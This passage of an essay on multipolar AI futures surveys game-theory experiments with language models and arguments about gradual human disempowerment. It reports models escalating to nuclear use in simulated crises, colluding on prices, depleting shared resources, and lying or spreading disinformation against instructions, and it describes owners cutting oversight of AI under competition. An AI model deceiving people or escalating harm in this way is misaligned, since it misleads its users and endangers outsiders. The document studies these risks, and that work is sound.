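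Some of Payne's games also had deadlines, and these changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, because it escalated when time was running out, against opponents that had learned to predict restraint. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

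The messages in Chupilkin's game were not binding, but they reduced the number of wars. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks. Another told its rival that it was attacking immediately.

### Cooperation changes with each new model

In 2025, each maker's models seemed to have a recognizable style of play. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example of two owners. Language models played against each other and against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After each phase, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

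Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded from almost 32,000 decisions that Google's Gemini models were ruthless and adaptable, OpenAI's were cooperative even when others exploited them, and Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to forgive. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had also found differences between makers' models. In that study, successive generations of agents decided how much to give one another, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

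The developers' styles have not lasted across model generations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded about 827,000 decisions. Cooperation by Google's models rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study all cooperated close to 70 percent of the time. For comparison, people playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate about 37 percent of the time.

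An owner that trusted a rival because the rival's AI had always cooperated could therefore lose the basis for that trust with the next software update. Cooperation earlier in a game may not predict cooperation later in the same game either. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its decisions in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of its decisions in the tenth.

Whether today's models cooperate also depends on whether they will meet again. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that all six of their models consistently defected when they played only once. Defecting is the rational choice given the payoffs, but it is worrying if the first round could be a decisive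 attack.

### Sharing a resource

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a group of agents can avoid using up a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules, the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. Each round the agents take what they want, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5, the fish die out.

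Five agents can each take 10 units a round indefinitely, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and in the third round they empty the lake. They end up with 160 units in total, whereas restraint would have given them at least 600 over the game's 12 rounds.

Only a small fraction of the 2024 models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models sustained the resource more often, which suggested that more capable models might solve the problem.

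Later results give less reason to expect better reasoning to make agents cooperate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which models built for step-by-step reasoning were more likely to live off others' contributions and to avoid paying to punish those who did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably bring cooperation. An agent that understands how overfishing depletes a shared lake may still see that limiting its own catch leaves it with fewer fish while everyone shares the benefit.

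In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a lake could write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could fine agents that took too much, move resources between members, or expel someone. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted those laws down. More reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each helped somewhat. Rival owners could face the same difficulty even if software enforced their treaties perfectly, because they would still have to agree to be bound by them.

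### Contracts and loyal agents

Binding rules can work very well when agents accept them. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation: repeated play, public reputations, a mediator to which agents can delegate their choices, and contracts that move payoffs from one player to another. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when agents kept changing partners.

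A simple contract can make cooperation the better choice for both players. In one game from the experiment, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so even a completely selfish agent should cooperate. However, the experiment guarantees the payment, and the five owners have nobody to enforce one.

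The models seem to understand conditional deals. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options on a sample of arms-control questions. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This is much the same idea as in the programs that hold back only if the other side will.

It is less clear whether loyalty to an owner helps or harms cooperation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) notes that developers have mostly trained models to help whoever is talking to them, but an agent negotiating for its owner spends its time talking to the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats loyalty as a matter of controlling information, and finds that neither general ability nor existing alignment training guarantees it. Training against an opponent that tried to work out the owner's secrets cut leaks in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage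 points.

These results show how well an agent serves one side. There is little direct evidence on how an agent's loyalty affects what the two sides achieve together, and it could help or hurt. An agent that keeps its owner's secrets preserves one of Fearon's causes of war, since the rival can't tell how strong the owner is. But an owner that expects its agent to give those secrets away may refuse to negotiate at all.

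*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) is closer to the question because its self-interested agents write contracts with one another. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal. Owners in a multipolar world would also be unequal, and the earlier sections suggest that a weaker side with reason to fear the future is especially hard to satisfy.

### When cooperation harms everyone else

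Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders. Two armies in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate by holding back, which keeps the peace, but two shops cooperate by keeping their prices high, which makes customers pay more.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude. Each program set a seller's prices and learned from the resulting profits. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and prices later climbed back. Affonso cites research of this kind as evidence that AI systems can develop strategies that nobody programmed and that have economic consequences.

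The sellers' arrangement is stable because each seller can punish the other for leaving it. The peaceful cartel of AI owners described earlier could last for the same reason. If an experiment measures only how often agents cooperate, such an arrangement would count as a success.

### How much depends on the wording

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) first checked whether models understood a game, then drew conclusions from how they played it. The game is a race between two to five AI companies. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins 100 but may lose everything, and the probability of losing depends on how often it chose unsafe development.

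Companies have a strong incentive to cut corners once. Suppose two companies play nine rounds at the highest risk setting, where always choosing the unsafe option would give the winner a 90 percent chance of losing everything. If both always play safe, they share the prize, and each ends with 59, including its earnings along the way. If one company plays unsafe once and the other never does, the first gets ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so its expected total is about 99.

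Pham and colleagues tested seven models. Some could recite the rules but struggled to keep track of the race or calculate what a choice was worth. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or relabeling the moves without changing the rules, could change what they did next. Adding companies had no consistent effect across models, unlike adding a third agent in Chupilkin's game.

The models' advice also depends on which country they are advising. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because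 their nuclear policies differ.

How warlike a model seems depends heavily on the game. In Chupilkin's experiment, Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful model and started no wars in the basic version. In Payne's, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again, which probably encouraged boldness. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, in which a nuclear exchange makes a better story than a quiet retreat. Neither experiment had real consequences for the models or for people.

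Some results vary less from model to model. All four of Chupilkin's models always ended up at war when they knew how long the game would last. All eight of Jensen and colleagues' models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use. All six of Tewolde and colleagues' models defected when they played only once. These findings are more believable because they fit the theory well. But the models may partly be repeating theory from their training data, and all of them are older and less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, let alone the systems the debate concerns.

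The games also leave out the owner. Researchers prompt the model to maximize its score or defend its country, and the model decides the rest. The owner of an obedient AI could tell it that losing a province is better than risking a nuclear war. Payne's models never made a concession, but his game rewarded winning, and no owner had told them when to give in.

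## Whether careful actors can keep pace with ruthless ones

Even without a war, a multipolar world could end gradually if one owner kept outgrowing the others. A ruthless owner might do so because it devotes no resources to caution. According to one argument in the alignment literature, careful owners could keep up.

### A majority that copies

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1 percent. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can follow a strategy as good as the AI's. The AI and the 99 groups then have equal prospects, so each can expect 1 percent of the influence over the future, and the people together can expect 99 percent. The same reasoning applies if careful actors control the 99 percent and a ruthless owner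 with an obedient AI controls the 1 percent.

This is an average. If a single winner takes everything, the ruthless owner still has a 1 percent chance of ruling the world.

The essay's title refers to the assumption that, whatever strategy the rival uses, a similar-sized group of people has a strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

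The argument builds on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The players in these games divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. If a majority knows its opponents' plan and is at least *k* times their size, where *k* is a whole number, it can form *k* groups of the opponents' size that each follow the same plan, and expect at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total.

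| Ruthless owner's share of resources | Full copies the others can form (*k*) | Share the others can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 40% | 1 | 50% |
| Over 50% | 0 | No guarantee |

In the third row, the majority has 60 percent of the resources but can secure only half of the total, because the resources it has left after copying the minority once may do badly. For example, suppose five players each start with a dollar and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. If two allies choose different colors, the other three do best by splitting two to one, which leaves them with $2.50 of the $5.

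### What copying requires

Careful owners can copy how a ruthless rival chooses its moves without repeating the moves themselves. Some moves can't be repeated, since nobody else can buy the best lithium mine once the rival has bought it. Taylor notes that the right action depends on a player's position, so each group has to copy a way of turning its own position into resources. In Christiano's version, the careful side uses whatever procedure the rival used to find its strategy. If the rival's AI compared ten thousand investments, the careful owner's AI can do the same for its own owner's position.

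Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, worried that a rival might have a long-term plan that the careful side could not see or understand. Christiano's answer works for making money, because an owner can find a good investment without knowing what its rival has invested in, but not for defense, where the owner has to stop the particular attack the rival has prepared.

Wei Dai also saw a conflict between controlling an AI and using it to compete. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the AI's position is improving and still be unable to respond, except by letting another AI choose all the moves. Christiano replied that a person can give an AI a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep that person in control of it. But the owner then has to trust the AI's judgment about what counts as control, and an owner that insists on understanding every move will fall behind less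 demanding rivals.

### Where a ruthless owner has the advantage

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to align AI, so only those who don't care what it does could use it fully. This problem disappears if every owner's AI is obedient, but several others remain because they come from what the owners want.

The owner who minds destruction least has an advantage in making threats. Suppose an owner with 1 percent of the world threatens to destroy it unless it gets half. If the others think the threat is real with probability *q*, refusing leaves them with an expected 99 × (1 − *q*) percent of the world, and giving in leaves them with 50 percent. They should refuse unless *q* is above 49.5 percent. But if the owner demands only 10 percent, they should give in once *q* is above about 9 percent. That owner would then have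 ten times its original share, and the others can't copy the strategy, because they want the world to survive.

Protecting people also puts an owner at a disadvantage. An owner who cares about human life has to guard food, air and water against a rival who may not care about it. Christiano mentions putting people in storage and reviving them later, though he expects most people would hate this. People also want to keep talking to outsiders, which exposes them to manipulation by a rival's AI. They could cut off contact, but they would lose a lot by doing so.

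Careful people need time to work out what they want. Flexible influence is meant to let them wait, but Wei Dai pointed out that some important decisions may come too early for that. A rival's binding threat, for example, could force them to choose before they have thought it through.

Simple goals have an advantage too. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, observed that AIs and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that alliances are easier to form around simple goals. An owner who wants profit can check their AI's performance every quarter, but one who wants a wise and happy society may not know for decades whether their AI is succeeding. Christiano thinks people with complicated goals can still cooperate fairly well by dividing what they earn, voting on how to use it, or holding lotteries.

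Finally, a ruthless owner can lie, cheat and steal, and ordinary owners may become more willing to do so once machines can do it for them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal instead of specifying each action. The machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions.

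### Advantages that grow

How much these handicaps matter depends on whether they build up over time. Suppose the rival saves everything for the future, while everyone else saves a tenth and spends the rest. The rival's 1 unit then competes with 9.9 units instead of 99, and the rival ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and thinks the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

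Faster growth is more dangerous. In this table, the careful owners start with 99 percent of the world's resources, and their holdings grow by 10 percent a year.

| Ruthless owner's yearly growth | Years until it equals all the others combined |
|---|---|
| 11% | 508 |
| 15% | 103 |
| 30% | 28 |

An owner that skips safety tests might grow faster for a few years, but probably not for centuries. Feeding and housing people is a permanent expense, though it might become tiny relative to a very rich economy. If that expense slowed the careful owners' growth from 10 percent to 9.99 percent a year, a rival growing at 10 percent would need about 50,000 years to catch up.

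Careful owners also have an alternative to copying ruthless ones. Christiano concludes that in practice a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. The careful owners would need the kind of enforcement described earlier, and they would have to act while they are still a majority.

### Values that win by consuming

In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might be at a disadvantage even if aligning AI took no extra effort or resources. He accepts that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost anything. But AI could do all the work in service of human values, just as a parent who can't fight can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard.

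His hardest case is what he calls "locust-like" values, which favor growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for their own sake. Suppose a civilization spreading through space could reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner by burning everything in the present one. Anyone who wanted to use the present galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would find this absurdly wasteful, but a civilization with locust-like values would do it and reach the next galaxy first.

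Most rivals would agree not to waste galaxies, because they have a use for the resources. A locust wants the burning itself, so it has no reason to agree. Carlsmith therefore thinks careful people may have to prevent such values from arising or gaining power. He finds this alarming, because it could require limits on reproduction, growth and technology, and whoever enforced the limits might abuse that power. He still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of such control. Any body that could impose it on all five owners would be a singleton.

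Carlsmith admits that he can give the competitor any possible values, which makes it easy to find one with an advantage. The closest real owner to such a competitor might be a company that spends all its income on more chips and factories without considering what they are for.

Ruthless actors' advantage may also be smaller than it looks. If defenders can hold what they have, a faster rival gains only what nobody has claimed. A reader of the talk thought defense was about 80 percent likely to have the advantage in space, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation.

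Locusts gain from the competition they create. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of competition from an arms race, which everyone involved would rather stop. Owners could end up in an arms race even if none of them were ruthless.

### Companies that each do what their owners ask

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how ordinary competition could destroy humanity. Companies start to use software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because they are faster, and eventually the ones in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can together supply everything they need. They sell people such cheap goods that regulators can't show that consumers have suffered harm. By the time people realize the companies are not acting in humanity's interest, they depend on the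 companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and everyone dies.

Critch tells the story in several ways. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules relax them after seeing looser countries boom. Every version involves the same pressure to produce more, so they all end the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, whoever is in front. Aligning or closing one company may therefore change little, and Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well.

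An obvious objection to Critch's story is that shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI that serves its company's owners should warn them about the shortage and protect the air as energetically as it builds factories. The story also describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of their training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment rather than a new problem.

The story needs a further step if the AI is obedient. Suppose each board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that its decisions are what the owners want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that it will misjudge the owners' wishes more often, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors have already cut back their own meetings. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would fall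 behind its competitors.

Small errors can accumulate when a board reviews decisions less often. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of being one the board would accept, a review after every 100 decisions will find no mistakes 99 percent of the time. If the board waits for 10,000 decisions, the chance of finding none falls to 37 percent, and later decisions may already depend on earlier mistakes.

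AI companies are already under this kind of pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that they are giving AI agents more of the research, the review of other agents' work, and the decisions about what to do next. It cites a report by Anthropic that Claude spends about 80 percent of its session time waiting for human input. If nothing else slowed the work, a company that eliminated the waiting could finish in a fifth of the time. A company that fears its rival's lead will become permanent has a strong reason to try, even if all its employees are careful. This supports the claim that competition makes owners give up control, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep doing so as the danger grew.

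### Whether markets reward good behavior

Competition can also make companies treat people better, since customers can leave a company that treats them badly. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), several imperfectly aligned AI providers could together serve a user well if some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's own. If one medical AI favors its maker's drug and another favors a competing drug, their biases may cancel out.

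Biases that all the providers share do not cancel out. If every provider wants the user to spend more time with its product, any weighted average of the providers' goals will also favor more time. The same would be true if every company wanted to employ fewer people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models in simulations to test what happens when they get better at selling products, winning elections and attracting attention on social media.

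| Setting | Gain from training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models lied without being asked to, even when they were instructed to be truthful. A reward for beating the competition was enough to cause this, without any reckless actor. But a model that lies after its owner has told it not to is disobedient, so the experiment doesn't show what perfectly obedient AIs would do. Owners of obedient AIs would have to decide whether to accept lower sales to keep them truthful.

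### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot function without human work. If AI does that work instead, people lose this less obvious source of influence.

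In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Most people have money because companies need their work, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. If AI replaces the workers, people will earn less from work, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and uses machines as police has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable because they don't depend on their people's taxes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the result isn't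 inevitable.

Culture has also been limited in how harmful it could become, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually lost them. An ideology that spreads among AIs could survive without human followers.

Efforts to protect one of these systems can weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits from automation to lobby against restrictions on it.

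People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose the income of ordinary households starts at 60 percent of the economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while the economy grows by 30 percent a year. After 20 years, those households earn 1.8 times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 0.6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and other necessities.

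The loss may be hard to notice at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will initially compete with other people who use AI, and only later with AI working alone. Early on, each worker who loses a job may therefore seem to have lost it to a more productive person.

A temporary loss of influence would be less serious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. People who can still vote out their government and seize data centers have a way to regain it, even if AI makes almost all daily decisions. They lose it once the government ignores election results and machines guard the data centers.

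### Whether a warning would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AIs own nothing, all the income from their work goes to their owners, who could ask truthful AI advisers where events are leading. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate to change course, and their repeated dealings would make cooperation easier. The essay estimates that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

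This reply is persuasive on behalf of the five owners, but it offers much less to everyone else. The result could resemble the peaceful cartel described earlier, in which billions of people have no say in how the world is run.

A warning also helps only people who can act on it. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, and emissions have remained high. A prime minister may learn from an excellent AI adviser that automating the army is dangerous for all countries, but that stopping alone would be dangerous for her own. If the AI serves the ministry rather than her, it will advise whatever is good for the ministry.

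A participant in the discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asked what would happen if everyone had an aligned AI that represented them and controlled their assets. People with substantial assets could probably keep their influence, because their AI would invest as well as anyone else's. Someone with only a salary would have very little for their AI to bargain with, however well it represented them.

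Taxes could give those people a share. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AIs run corporations, argues that governments can tax these firms and redistribute the money, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should adopt a tax on AI while they still need their citizens' support. The timing matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect even the vote to lose force as the state depends less on people. A tax that people win while they can still strike may last longer than one they ask for afterward, though a later government could repeal it.

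Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that slows it down. He expects people who see their jobs and influence disappearing to organize, protest and elect governments that promise to stop it. They may react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur, so he thinks a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely.

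Resistance could prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it could also make the world less peaceful. Jedlička expects that the spread of AI could bring major social conflict. Like a state that expects its rival to overtake it, people who expect to be powerless in ten years have a reason to fight while they still can.
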